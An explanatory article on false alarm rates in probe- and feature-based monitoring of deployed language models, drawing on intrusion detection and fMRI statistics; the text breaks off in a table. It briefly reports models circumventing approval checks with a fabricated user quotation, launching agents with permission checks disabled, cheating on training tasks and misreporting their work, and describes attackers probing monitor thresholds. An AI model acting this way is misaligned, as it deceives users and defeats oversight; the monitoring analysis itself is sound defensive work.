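# False alarm rates in feature-based monitoring of deployed language models

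## Why rare events make most alarms false

Feature-based monitoring checks the numbers a language model computes internally during use for signs of misuse, deception or other unwanted behaviour. Developers combine those numbers into a score and raise an alarm when the score is high enough. An alarm is false if the score was high but nothing was wrong. A false alarm rate of one in a hundred is tolerable for many tests, but it can make a monitor on a popular language model unworkable, because nearly all of the traffic is harmless and one in a hundred of those harmless requests sets off an alarm.

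### Activations, probes and thresholds

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. An *activation* is the vector of numbers the model computes for a token at a given layer. In a large model, this vector has thousands of entries, which carry a good deal of information about what the text means. A *probe* is a small classifier that uses activations to predict whether the text has a particular property. To build one, a researcher collects messages that people have labelled as having or lacking the property, runs them through the model, records the activations and fits weights that separate the two groups.

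Suppose activations had only three entries, and a developer had trained a probe to detect requests for help with burglary. The probe multiplies the entries by 2, −1 and 1, adds the results, subtracts 1, and converts the total x into a score between 0 and 1 with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−x). A user asks how to open the neighbours' back door while they are away, and the activation at the last token of the message is (1.5, 0.2, 1.7). The total is 3.0 − 0.2 + 1.7 − 1 = 3.5, and the score is 0.97. Another user, who is writing a crime novel, asks how her burglar would get in. The activation for her message is (1.2, 0.5, 1.6), which gives a total of 2.5 and a score of 0.92. The monitor raises an alarm when a score reaches the *threshold*. With a threshold of 0.9, both messages raise alarms, and the novelist's is a false alarm. A threshold of 0.95 would avoid that false alarm, but it would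 also miss a burglar whose message scored 0.93.

Scores can also come from a *dictionary feature*, which is learned without labels. A second network, a sparse autoencoder, learns to rebuild each activation from a few directions in a large dictionary. People then read the texts in which a direction is strongest and name it, for instance "deception". The direction's strength in a new activation serves as a score, and a developer can set a threshold on it, as with a probe. But the direction wasn't trained to distinguish deceptive text from honest text, so its name is an interpretation that still has to be tested.

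A threshold on any score fixes two rates. The *false-positive rate* is the share of benign cases that raise an alarm, and the *detection rate* (or true-positive rate) is the share of truly harmful cases that do. Researchers can measure both in a laboratory, given enough labelled examples of each kind. The *base rate* is the share of all cases that are truly harmful, and it depends only on the traffic. The person answering the alarms wants to know the *precision*, the share of alarms that are correct, which depends on all three rates.

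### Precision from Bayes' rule

Write π for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false-positive rate. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a case is harmful, given that it raised an alarm:

P(harmful | alarm) = P(alarm | harmful) × P(harmful) / P(alarm)

The numerator is dπ. Alarms arise in two ways, from harmful cases, which contribute dπ, and from benign ones, which contribute f(1 − π). P(alarm) is the sum of the two, and so

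precision = dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π))

Suppose a service has 10 million conversations a day, of which 1 in 100,000 is harmful, and a monitor detects 90% of the harmful ones. The monitor then catches 90 of the 100 harmful conversations each day. The other 9,999,900 conversations are benign, and the false-positive rate determines how many of them also end up in the queue.

| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | True alarms a day | Precision |
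|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 100,000 | 90 | 0.09% |
| 0.05% | about 5,000 | 90 | 1.8% |
| 9 in a million | about 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 1 in a million | about 10 | 90 | 90% |

At a false-positive rate of 1%, a reviewer would open more than a thousand conversations for each harmful one. If each took five minutes, reviewing a day's alarms would keep about a thousand people busy for eight hours. Cutting the false-positive rate by a factor of twenty, which may be hard, still leaves 98 in 100 alarms false. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate must be about 9 in a million, or roughly the detection rate times the base rate (0.9 × 0.00001). This shortcut works whenever the events are rare. The table's figures are also optimistic because they assume detection stays at 90%. In practice, a developer usually lowers the false-positive rate by raising the threshold, which also lowers the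 detection rate.

It would be a mistake to conclude that the alarm at 1% carries no information. In terms of odds,

true alarms : false alarms = (d / f) × (π / (1 − π))

and d/f is 90, so an alarm makes harm ninety times as likely, in odds, as it was before. That is strong evidence by most standards. The trouble is that the odds began at 1 to 99,999, and multiplying by 90 brings them only to about 1 to 1,111. The formula also indicates where effort pays. A monitor that caught all 100 harmful conversations instead of 90, with the false-positive rate still at 1%, would raise the precision from 0.09% to 0.10%. Halving the false-positive rate would double it.

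How much low precision matters depends on what happens after an alarm. If the alarm bans a user, a precision of 0.09% is indefensible. If it only sends the conversation to a slower and better classifier, that classifier's task is far easier than it would be without the first filter, because about 1 in 1,100 of the conversations it receives is harmful, instead of 1 in 100,000.

The summary figures that papers on detectors usually report don't show how many alarms would be false. A monitor that never raised an alarm would be right 99.999% of the time, so accuracy is useless here. A better figure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes, and the area under it equals the probability that a random harmful case scores above a random benign one. Because the AUROC doesn't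 depend on a particular threshold, it is useful for comparing detectors but a poor guide to running one. Any sensible detector with 90% detection at a 1% false-positive rate has an AUROC of at least 0.945, yet on the traffic above more than 99.9% of its alarms at that threshold are false. For half of the alarms to be true at 90% detection, the false-positive rate would have to be about 9 in a million. The part of the curve below that rate contributes at most 0.000009 to the area, so two detectors could have the same AUROC to three decimal places even if one was usable in that range and the other caught nothing there.

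By contrast, conversations that raise no alarm are nearly always benign. At the 1% threshold, roughly 9.9 million conversations raise no alarm, and ten of them are harmful, or about one in a million. This mostly reflects how rare harmful conversations are, since a conversation picked at random is already 99.999% likely to be benign.

### Many signals at once

So far we have considered one score with one threshold. A developer with a dictionary of features or a set of probes will be tempted to monitor many signals and respond if any of them fires. This creates additional false alarms, even when each signal is good.

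Let there be m signals, each with false-positive rate p, and suppose that on benign cases they fire independently of one another. A benign case gets past one signal with probability 1 − p and past all of them with probability (1 − p)^m. It therefore trips at least one with probability

1 − (1 − p)^m

With p at 1%, ten signals flag 9.6% of benign cases, a hundred flag 63%, and a thousand flag nearly all of them. When mp is small, the formula gives approximately mp, so the panel's false-positive rate grows almost in proportion to the number of signals. The earlier monitor reached 50% precision with a false-positive rate of 9 in a million. A panel of a hundred such signals would flag about 0.09% of benign conversations, or 9,000 a day. Even if the panel caught all 100 harmful conversations, its precision would be only about 1.1%. A panel's operator needs to control the false discovery rate,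 which is the expected share of alarms that are false.

Independence is a strong assumption, and signals drawn from a single model will often violate it. Features labeled "deception" and "concealment", for example, probably respond to many of the same texts, such as spy novels. A hundred signals with a 1% false positive rate each produce an average of one false signal per benign case whether or not they are correlated, but correlation changes how those false signals are distributed across cases. If all hundred were copies of one another, 1% of benign cases would set off every signal and the rest would set off none. If no two ever fired on the same case, every benign case would set off exactly one. If they were independent, 63% of benign cases would set off at least one. For related features, the share should mostly be between 1% and 63%, and measuring it requires running the whole panel on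 benign traffic and counting the cases that set off any signal.

Low correlation between signals increases false alarms when any one signal can raise the alarm, but reduces them when two signals must agree. If two detectors each have a 1% false-positive rate and catch 90% of harmful cases, and both their false positives and their misses are independent, they will both fire on 1 in 10,000 benign cases and 81% of harmful ones. In the worked example, that gives 81 true alarms a day and about 1,000 false ones, a precision of 7.5%, compared with 0.09% for either detector alone. The workshop paper *Activation Monitoring*, which compares probes with classifiers that read the text itself, offers some support for this approach. Its abstract reports that the two kinds of monitor made uncorrelated errors, and recommends combining them. The benefit may not hold at very strict thresholds, however. Errors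 can be uncorrelated over a whole test set and still coincide on the few strange benign messages that score highest on both monitors, and at a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 those messages are the only false alarms left.

### Axelsson and the intrusion alarms

Computer security researchers faced this problem about 25 years before anyone was monitoring chatbots. An intrusion detection system reads a computer network's logs and raises an alarm when it finds signs of a break-in. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), Stefan Axelsson, then at Chalmers University of Technology, argued that designers of such systems had misjudged what limits them. A fuller journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, followed in August 2000. The base-rate fallacy is judging a test by its accuracy and forgetting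 how rare the condition is. Axelsson's first example is a medical test that is 99% accurate, for a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill.

Axelsson's installation is small, with a few tens of workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users. It writes about a million audit records a day. He supposes that there are two attempted intrusions a day and that each touches ten records. He took the figure of ten from an earlier study of the traces that attacks left in system logs. The base rate is then 20 records in a million, or 2 in 100,000, which is twice the rate in the worked example above. One security officer, who has other duties, answers the alarms.

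Axelsson calculated that with perfect detection and a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, 66% of alarms would be real. Lowering the detection rate to a more realistic 70% reduced that share only to 58%. The false alarm rate mattered much more. He treated ten records as one event, which gives 100,000 events a day. At 1 false alarm per 1,000 events, the officer would face 100 false alarms a day and at most 2 true ones, a precision of about 2%. Axelsson expected that by then no one would care when the alarm went off.

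How many false alarms a person will tolerate is the least certain part of the argument, as Axelsson knew. Nobody had tested this for intrusion detection, so he relied on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and large ships. These seemed to indicate that most operators would lose faith in a device well before half of its alarms were false. He also cited old advice to burglars to tackle an alarm system during normal working hours, when the staff are used to false alarms and slow to react.

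Axelsson then compared his requirement, 70% detection at 1 false alarm in 100,000 events, with published tests of real systems. Every anomaly detector, the kind that flags whatever is unusual for a user or machine, had a false alarm rate at least ten times too high. The weaker systems as a group exceeded the target rate by a factor of ten to a thousand, so somewhere between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 of their alarms would be genuine. Some other systems came close to the target, including the best performer in a large evaluation for the US defence research agency DARPA, which tested systems that match known patterns of attack. Axelsson doubted that these results would hold in the field. When the DARPA testers introduced attacks that were new to the systems, detection fell sharply but false alarms did not rise. He conjectured that the testers had varied the attacks but not the harmless background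 traffic. A detector that treats only a narrow range of behaviour as normal would pass such a test and then raise false alarms constantly at a real site. He couldn't check this because US export restrictions kept him from getting the data. The same concern applies equally to any probe whose false-positive rate was measured on a tidy set of benign examples.

He concluded that false alarms should be compared with the number of intrusions expected, and that comparing them with the number of possible false alarms is misleading. A 0.1% rate looks excellent as a share of possible false alarms but hopeless when compared with the expected intrusions. He thought the problem would get worse as faster computers wrote more logs, since the number of attacks might not grow as quickly. He conceded that his own base rate was subjective and called for someone to measure it.

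### Published base rates

A few language model developers have published measurements of how common certain events are. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, about 0.07% of active users show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. The shares of messages are smaller, at 0.01% for psychosis or mania and 0.05% for suicidal thoughts or intent. The 0.05% figure also includes implicit indicators, so it covers a slightly broader category than the 0.15% figure for users.

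The unit makes a visible difference to precision. A detector with 90% detection and a 1% false-positive rate would have a precision of about 12% if it achieved those rates on users at a base rate of 0.15%, and about 0.9% if it achieved them on messages at a base rate of 0.01%. (Whether to count alarms by message, by conversation or by task becomes a pressing question with agents.)

OpenAI obtained the figures by writing detailed guides to what such conversations look like, which it calls taxonomies, and applying them to production traffic. It describes the figures as an initial analysis that may change significantly, and warns that because these events are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the numbers a lot. It adds in a footnote that its system has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases. OpenAI gives neither a false-positive rate nor a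 detection rate for the system, so nobody outside the company can work out how far the published share is from the true one.

Estimates like these also become outdated. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.4 Thinking describes an attempt to measure rates of unwanted behaviour before release. The company took recent de-identified user conversations with the previous model, had the new model regenerate the final reply in each, and labelled the replies automatically. It lists drift in what users send and in its own processing among the method's imperfections.

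Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives upper limits on how often the model itself misbehaves. An automated pipeline examines the model's completions after the fact in Anthropic's internal traffic, which includes staff use and test transcripts. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, the pipeline found Fable 5.1 working around a restriction to finish a task. In one case, a check required the user's explicit approval before a deletion, and the model satisfied it with a quotation the user had never written. In fewer than 0.001% of completions, the pipeline found scripts that would launch further agents with permission checks switched off. That limit is 1 in 100,000, the same as the base rate in the worked example. The true rates may be well below these limits, and rates in public traffic may differ. An appendix to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the pipeline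 and its evaluation, but the system card gives no error rates with these figures.

The measured rate of a behavior also depends on what a classifier counts. While training the same model, Anthropic used one classifier to look for cheating, defined as seeking answers or hidden tests the model was not supposed to have. Attempts appeared in roughly 20% of episodes on one group of training tasks, while attempts that earned a reward appeared in about 0.06% of episodes on a large family of coding tasks. Either number could be called "the rate of cheating", but they differ by a factor of about 300. The comparison is rough because the two groups of tasks are not identical. Another classifier, for cases where the model's report on its work contradicted what it had done, flagged 0.18% of episodes. Anthropic built it to flag only clear-cut cases, so the true share is probably higher.

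Even with a settled definition, one cannot simply read a base rate off a detector. What the developer observes is the *flag rate*, the share of all traffic that raises an alarm, rightly or wrongly. Call it r. From the two sources of alarms, r = dπ + f(1 − π), and solving for the base rate gives

π = (r − f) / (d − f)

If a detector flags 0.07% of cases and catches 90% of the harmful ones, the base rate depends on how often it flags benign cases. The base rate is 0.078% if the false-positive rate is zero, 0.022% if the false-positive rate is 0.05%, and zero if the false-positive rate is 0.07%, in which case every flag is an error. Telling these possibilities apart requires knowing the false-positive rate to within a few hundredths of a percentage point. A test on a thousand benign examples is too small for this, because at any of these rates it would most likely produce one false alarm or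 none. The flag rate is even less informative in the worked example, where a monitor with a 1% false-positive rate flags 1.0009% of traffic and would flag 1.0000% if there were no harmful conversations at all.

Reviewing the flagged cases by hand removes much of this uncertainty if the reviewers can recognise which are harmful, but it doesn't reveal the cases the detector missed. In the worked example, ten harmful conversations a day raise no alarm, and someone who read 10,000 randomly chosen unflagged conversations would have about a 1% chance of finding one. A base rate calculated from confirmed alarms is therefore a minimum estimate.

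Anthropic had this problem in 2026 when it searched for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during security tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. The search that collected those transcripts had missed some others, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and sent 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. Claude found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe, or about 1 in 120 million transcripts. A break-in whose transcript showed no sign of internet access would not have reached the review.

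## Brain imaging: what went wrong when thousands of points were tested at once

Brain imaging researchers set thresholds on tens of thousands of signals at once years before anyone had a dictionary of model features to monitor. Several groups have since measured how often these methods produced false alarms, and the causes they found can also affect panels of probes and features.

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow nearby nerve activity. The scanner divides the head into small boxes called *voxels*, usually a few millimetres across, and takes a reading from each one every two or three seconds. At a resolution of three millimetres, a whole brain contains roughly 50,000 voxels, according to *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging*. During the scan, the person alternates between two activities, such as reading words and looking at abstract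 patterns. Software then calculates, separately for each voxel, how closely the readings follow the switches between activities.

The result for each voxel is a *p-value*, the probability of a match at least that close if the activity made no difference there. A researcher who reports every voxel with p below 0.001 accepts a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* gives this threshold as the common standard in early studies. It is fifty times stricter than the 0.05 typical of other research, but it still isn't strict enough, because if the activity affects none of the 50,000 voxels, about 50 will pass anyway. If the voxels were independent, the probability that none passed would be 0.999^50,000, or about 2 in 10^22.

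### Family-wise error and the Bonferroni correction

The *family-wise error rate* is the probability of at least one false alarm in a whole set of tests. The simplest way to limit it is the *Bonferroni correction*. To keep the family-wise error rate at or below α across m tests, a researcher requires each test to reach

p < α / m

This works because the probability that at least one of several things happens can't exceed the sum of their separate probabilities, and here the sum is m × α/m = α. The limit holds whether or not the tests are correlated. For 50,000 voxels and a family-wise error rate of 5%, each voxel must reach p < 0.05/50,000, or one in a million.

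The Bonferroni correction also lowers the detection rate. Suppose a voxel really does respond, and its response is on average four times its standard error, the typical error due to chance. The voxel would pass a threshold of p < 0.001, or about 3.09 standard errors, 82% of the time. It would pass the Bonferroni threshold, about 4.75 standard errors, 23% of the time.

Some of that loss is unnecessary, since neighbouring voxels share much of their signal, partly because researchers average each voxel with its neighbours to reduce noise. As an extreme example, if the 50,000 voxels were really 5,000 groups of ten identical copies, a threshold of one in a million would hold the family-wise error rate to 0.5%, ten times stricter than the researcher wanted. Imaging researchers therefore looked for corrections that account for the correlation, and some continued to use no formal correction.

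### The dead salmon

Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, showed that skipping the correction can produce false alarms. They scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people in social situations, with 12 seconds of rest between photographs, and asked it which emotion the person in each one was feeling. They then ran an ordinary analysis, comparing photographs with rest at p < 0.001 and ignoring any group of fewer than three adjacent voxels.

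Sixteen of the 8,064 voxels passed the uncorrected test. Several formed a cluster of 81 cubic millimetres inside the salmon's brain cavity, and in the journal version Bennett and colleagues also mention a smaller region in the spinal column. The team repeated the comparison with two corrections, one limiting the family-wise error rate to 5% and the other limiting the false discovery rate to 5%. Genovese, Lazar and Nichols had introduced the second method to brain imaging in 2002. No voxels passed with either correction, even when the team relaxed both limits to 25%.

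At p < 0.001, about 8 of the 8,064 voxels should pass by chance, so 16 is on the high side. The smoothing probably explains part of this, since it makes false positives appear in clumps. The team also did not correct for the similarity between consecutive scanner readings, and this omission can make p-values too small.

A dead fish is a useful test because its base rate of real brain activity is known to be zero, so every detection is an error. For the same reason, the experiment can't measure how much real activity the correction would miss, since a method that never reported anything would have done equally well on the salmon.

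Many fMRI studies did not correct for multiple tests. Bennett and colleagues counted the studies published in several journals in 2008 and found that 74% of those in *NeuroImage* had made the correction, as had 60% of those in *Social Cognitive and Affective Neuroscience*. At one conference poster session, only 9 out of 42 had. Many of the uncorrected studies relied on a stricter threshold for each voxel plus a minimum cluster size, and used the same values whether they were testing 15,000 voxels or 45,000. A monitoring team would make the same error if it chose a threshold for ten features and kept it when monitoring a thousand.

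### Cluster tests on people who were doing nothing

Correcting for the number of tests is not enough if the p-values are wrong. Among researchers who did correct, the most popular method was the cluster test, which has two thresholds. The researcher first keeps every voxel that passes a fairly loose *cluster-defining threshold*, such as p < 0.01, and groups adjacent ones into clusters. A cluster then counts as a finding only if it is so large that chance would produce one that size anywhere in the brain in at most 5% of studies. The software calculates this minimum size using a formula that relies on assumptions about how noise is spread through the brain.

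Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2015), in *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?*, tested the assumptions on real scans. They took public scans of 396 healthy people who had been given no task in the scanner, made up schedules of activity and rest, and analysed the scans as though the people had followed them. They tested for activity in single groups of 20 or 40 people, and for differences between two randomly drawn groups. Any significant cluster should have been a false positive. The share of analyses with at least one such cluster is the family-wise error rate, which the software was supposed to hold at 5%.

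An earlier version of *Cluster failure* (2016) reported about two million analyses run in SPM, FSL and AFNI, the three most widely used packages. The family-wise error rate reached 60% with a cluster-defining threshold of p = 0.01 and was much lower at p = 0.001. For tests of individual voxels, the rate stayed within 5% and was often well below it. Many researchers used an informal rule of p < 0.001 and at least 80 cubic millimetres, which produced false positives in 50% to 90% of the analyses in all but one of the software tools. The salmon's cluster would just have met that rule. The final version of the paper covered three million analyses and reported error rates of up to 70%.

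The formula assumed that the correlation between two voxels falls with distance along a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve, and that the image is equally smooth everywhere. In the real scans, voxels some distance apart were much more correlated than that curve predicts, so chance produced large clusters more often than the formula allowed. A strict cluster-defining threshold leaves only small clusters, for which the assumed curve is more accurate. False clusters appeared most often in the posterior cingulate, a region towards the back of the brain's midline, so a researcher who saw that region in several studies might mistake it for a replicated finding.

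Eklund and colleagues also tried a *permutation test*, which uses the data instead of a formula to set the limit on cluster size. To compare two groups, they shuffled people between the groups at random, repeated the whole analysis and recorded the largest cluster. They did this many times and set the limit at the size that only 5% of these largest clusters exceeded. This kept the error rate at 5% in comparisons of two groups, but the rate was still too high in some tests of a single group.

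Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018), in *Cluster failure revisited*, traced the remaining errors to artefacts in the scans. In recordings from Oulu in Finland, the signal near a large vein happened to follow the made-up schedules in many people. Using a classifier to remove such noise, together with a two-sided test, fixed the problem for scans from Beijing and Cambridge. For the Oulu scans, the classifier worked only after the team retrained it on them, possibly because they had a coarser resolution.

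In the same paper, the team tightened the target family-wise error rate from 5% to 1% in 18,000 analyses with the formula-based method. False positives should have fallen to a fifth of their previous number, but they fell only to 69%. The formula was least reliable in the far tail of the distribution, which is where a monitor that can allow only a few false alarms per million cases has to set its threshold. A developer who fits a bell curve to the scores of a few thousand benign messages and reads off a one-in-a-million threshold takes a similar risk, and can check the threshold by counting alarms on a large body of real benign traffic.

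### How far the cluster result reaches

The developers of AFNI objected to the 2016 paper's emphasis on the worst cases. *FMRI Clustering and False Positive Rates* (Cox, Chen and colleagues, 2017) pointed out that most of the published error rates were between 20% and 40% at the looser threshold and between 5% and 15% at the stricter one. A 15-year-old bug in AFNI, which the 2016 paper had blamed for particularly high error rates, changed the results by only a few percentage points. The developers also noted that the permutation test itself had reached an error rate of 40% in some conditions, and called the 2016 paper's conclusions "unnecessarily alarmist". They have a good case about the bug and about quoting maxima. But a test with a nominal error rate of 5% is still badly wrong if its actual rate is typically 20% to 40%. AFNI's developers responded by adding a permutation test and a noise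 model with longer tails.

Guillaume Flandin and Karl Friston, who work at the London centre that produces SPM, argued in *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* (2017) that the formula was only ever an approximation for high thresholds, so its failure at low ones was well known. When they repeated a two-group comparison at p = 0.001, the error rates were acceptable. On this view, the theory was sound and the researchers who chose p = 0.01 were at fault. But p = 0.01 was the default setting in FSL, which weakens this defence.

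Critics also questioned whether scans of resting brains can serve as data with no real effect to find, since people daydream in the scanner. Eklund's group replied in *A defense of using resting state fMRI as null data* (2017) that daydreams could create a false group result only if they were synchronised between people. The group had also split people who performed the same real task into two random halves and found the same error rates. Flandin and Friston objected more specifically that every person had been given the same made-up schedule. In 2018, Eklund and colleagues gave each person a different random schedule, and the error rates didn't improve and, if anything, got slightly worse.

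*Cluster failure* (2016) implied that its results cast doubt on some 40,000 fMRI studies, roughly the whole literature, a claim its authors had to retract. In a post on the NISOx blog, *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), Thomas Nichols wrote that he regretted the number. He estimated that 80% of the 40,000 papers contained original data, that 59% of those corrected for multiple tests, that 79% of those used cluster tests, and that 24% of those set the cluster-defining threshold at 0.01 or looser, which leaves about 3,600 papers. *Cluster failure revisited* later put the number at about 2,500 out of 23,000. The journal first declined to print a correction, on the grounds that it concerned interpretation and not fact, but then agreed.

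Nichols's calculation also suggested that about 13,000 papers had made the far more elementary mistake illustrated by the salmon study, which was to make no correction at all. That is several times as many as had used the worst cluster setting. Neither number is a count of false findings, because a strong effect would survive a better analysis. Eklund and colleagues advised readers to be most sceptical of uncorrected results and of clusters that only just passed.

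### Choosing and measuring on the same data

A third problem can arise even when the threshold is right. In *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) noticed that studies were reporting correlations between brain activity and personality that seemed too high to be possible. One study reported a correlation of 0.96 between proneness to anxiety and activity in a small brain region. Noise in either measurement lowers the correlation one can expect to observe. If a questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8 and a voxel has a reliability of 0.7, the expected correlation is at most √(0.8 × 0.7), or just under 0.75, even if the true personality trait and the true brain activity are perfectly correlated.

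Vul and colleagues asked how the correlations in 55 papers had been calculated, and received answers for 53. In 28 of those studies, the researchers had correlated every voxel with the personality score, kept the voxels with the highest correlations, and reported the correlation in those voxels, all using the same data. Most of the implausibly high values came from these 28 studies.

To show the effect, Vul and colleagues simulated 1,000 experiments on pure noise, each with 10 people and 10,000 voxels, and kept the voxels with a positive correlation at p < 0.01. About 100 voxels per experiment would pass by chance. With only ten people, a correlation must exceed about 0.72 to pass, so every selected voxel has a high correlation even though the data are noise. Averaging the selected voxels raises the correlation further. The paper also describes a search of 3,315 stocks over ten trading days,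 which found a set whose prices had a correlation of −0.87 with the temperature on Adak Island in Alaska.

Lieberman, Berkman and Wager replied in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (2009) that a search of the whole brain is a valid one-step test for where reliable correlations exist, and that the number reported afterwards only describes what the search found. In their view, Vul and colleagues had asked researchers how they plotted their results and mistaken the answers for a description of how they had tested them. Lieberman also told *The Psychologist* that the critics had left out about 50 correlations from the papers they reviewed, most of which went against their argument. Vul and colleagues acknowledged clerical omissions in an early version of their chart and corrected them. In *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies"*, Nichols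 and Poline (2009) called the critique overstated and objected to the demand that researchers retract or restate results.

The two sides were partly answering different questions. A voxel that survives a sound correction for multiple tests is good evidence that some correlation exists, which Vul and colleagues accepted in principle, but it is poor evidence of how large the correlation is. Someone running a monitor needs to know the size, because precision depends on the actual detection and false-positive rates.

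Suppose a developer has five deceptive transcripts, five honest ones, and 10,000 signals unrelated to deception. There are 252 ways to choose which five of the ten transcripts score highest, so each signal has a 1 in 252 chance of ranking all the deceptive ones on top. About 40 of the 10,000 signals will therefore have a perfect AUROC on these transcripts. On new transcripts, the same 40 would average 0.5, which is chance. Vul and colleagues recommended choosing the voxels with one half of the data and measuring the correlation with the other. Similarly, a monitor's published error rates can't come from the examples used to pick a feature or tune a threshold.

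### Random networks as dead salmon

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the salmon test to neural networks, with a network of random weights in place of the dead fish. Such a network has learned nothing, so any learned mechanism a method finds in it is a false alarm.

The paper's first example is a randomly initialised version of BERT, a small language model from 2018. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and correlated its activations with whether each review was positive. Some correlations were significant at p < 0.05, and a simple probe predicted the sentiment better than chance. The paper also cites earlier work by Heap and colleagues, who found that sparse autoencoders, the method behind dictionary features, produce features that seem interpretable even in random networks. It cites similar results from other groups for probes and for maps of which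 inputs mattered to a decision.

A Bonferroni correction would remove the weak correlations in the opening example, but not the success of the probe. For that the paper proposes a different comparison. One runs the same method on the trained network and on B randomised copies, and calculates

p = (1 + number of random copies that do at least as well) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 random copies matched the trained network's probe accuracy, p would be 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 copies, the lowest possible p is 1/21, just under 0.05.

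The results depended on the task. When the researchers trained sentiment probes on 1,000 sentences, every layer of the trained BERT clearly beat guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from 100 random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable from the random copies. In a third experiment, the researchers tried to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, another small model. The model's initial word vectors already explained about 45% of the variation. Randomising the layers above them reduced this to about 38% by the last layer, and the trained model's final layers did significantly better than the randomised ones.

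A probe can work on a random network because the words in the text carry information, and random layers scramble that information without destroying it. This weakens the claim that a probe detects something the model has computed, but it doesn't show that the probe would fail as an alarm. If "burglary" in the text is enough to identify most harmful requests, a probe on a random network could catch them too, much as a word filter would. It would presumably also raise false alarms on harmless requests, such as a novelist's request for help with a burglary scene. Comparison with random copies of the model therefore helps distinguish a probe that detects deception from one that detects words about deception.

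The paper describes random baselines as a low bar. It argues that several incompatible explanations will often fit a trained network equally well, a problem that correcting for multiple tests cannot solve. It recommends that researchers report their uncertainty and the alternatives they have ruled out. Its experiments cover three probing tasks on two small models, so they don't estimate how often probes on current large models would fail the test.

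### Where a monitor differs from a brain study

A brain study is a single analysis with a fixed number of voxels, so the researcher can accept a 5% chance of any false finding, apply the correction and publish. A monitor keeps testing new conversations for as long as the model is deployed. The service with 10 million conversations a day might use a panel of 100 signals. If the developer corrects within each conversation, so that a benign conversation has a 5% chance of setting off any signal, the panel can still flag up to 500,000 benign conversations a day. Correcting across the whole day means correcting for a billion tests, and each signal would need a false-positive rate of 5 in 100 billion. At that rate, a developer would have to run about 20 billion benign conversations to expect one false alarm from a given signal, so checking the threshold directly is infeasible.

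Few operators would want such a threshold, because it would miss most of the harmful conversations in order to limit false alarms to about 18 days a year. Operators can tolerate more false alarms than that, since each takes a reviewer only five minutes, while a single false cluster can ruin a brain imaging paper's conclusion.

Data with almost nothing to find is easier to get in monitoring than in brain imaging. Eklund's group had to wait for laboratories to share their scans, while a large AI developer collects millions of conversations every day, nearly all of them benign. But if 1 conversation in 100,000 is harmful and the developer wants a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, the sample contains as many harmful conversations as allowed false alarms. Treating the whole sample as benign would then push the threshold too high.

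The comparison also fails because attackers can adapt to the monitor, whereas scanner noise does not adapt to a statistical test. A person who wants help with a burglary can reword the request until it gets through, learning from each refusal something about where the threshold lies. The detection rate measured on last month's harmful requests may then be too optimistic, even if the developer carefully kept the test data separate. Attackers can also raise the false alarm rate by sending floods of harmless messages written to set off alarms, which leaves reviewers less time for the real ones.

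## Controlling the share of false alarms across a panel of features

The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of any false alarm, which is stricter than most operators need. In 1995 the statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed instead limiting the share of alarms that are false. Their method was one of the two corrections that left no active voxels in the scan of the dead salmon.

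### What the false discovery rate measures

Suppose a panel raises R alarms in a day and V of them are false. The *false discovery proportion* is V/R, or zero if there were no alarms. The *false discovery rate* (FDR) is its average over many such days:

FDR = E[V / max(R, 1)]

*Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) points out that the false discovery proportion on any day with alarms is one minus the precision. A target for the FDR is therefore close to what the reviewer wants to know, whereas a false-positive rate is not. *SAFFRON* (Ramdas, Zrnic and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a company that runs 1,000 tests in a week at a false-positive rate of 5% and makes 80 discoveries. Although nothing went wrong with any single test, 50 of the 80 discoveries are false.

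The FDR is only roughly one minus precision, because it averages the daily proportions of false alarms and ignores how many alarms each day brought. For example, a panel that raises a single, correct alarm on nine days out of ten and 91 false alarms on the tenth has an FDR of 10%, even though 91 of its 100 alarms are false. The *marginal* FDR instead divides the expected number of false alarms by the expected number of alarms, and one minus this figure is the precision given by Bayes' rule. Javanmard and Montanari (2016) show in *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance* that the two rates can differ widely when the number of alarms varies a lot. Features that tend to fire together cause this kind of variation.

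### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

The procedure starts from one p-value per test. Let m be the number of tests and α the target FDR. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest, and compare the kth smallest with αk/m. Find the largest k for which the p-value is within this limit, and raise an alarm for that test and every test with a smaller p-value. Here are ten invented p-values with a target of 10%:

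| Rank k | p-value | Limit (0.10 × k/10) | Within limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
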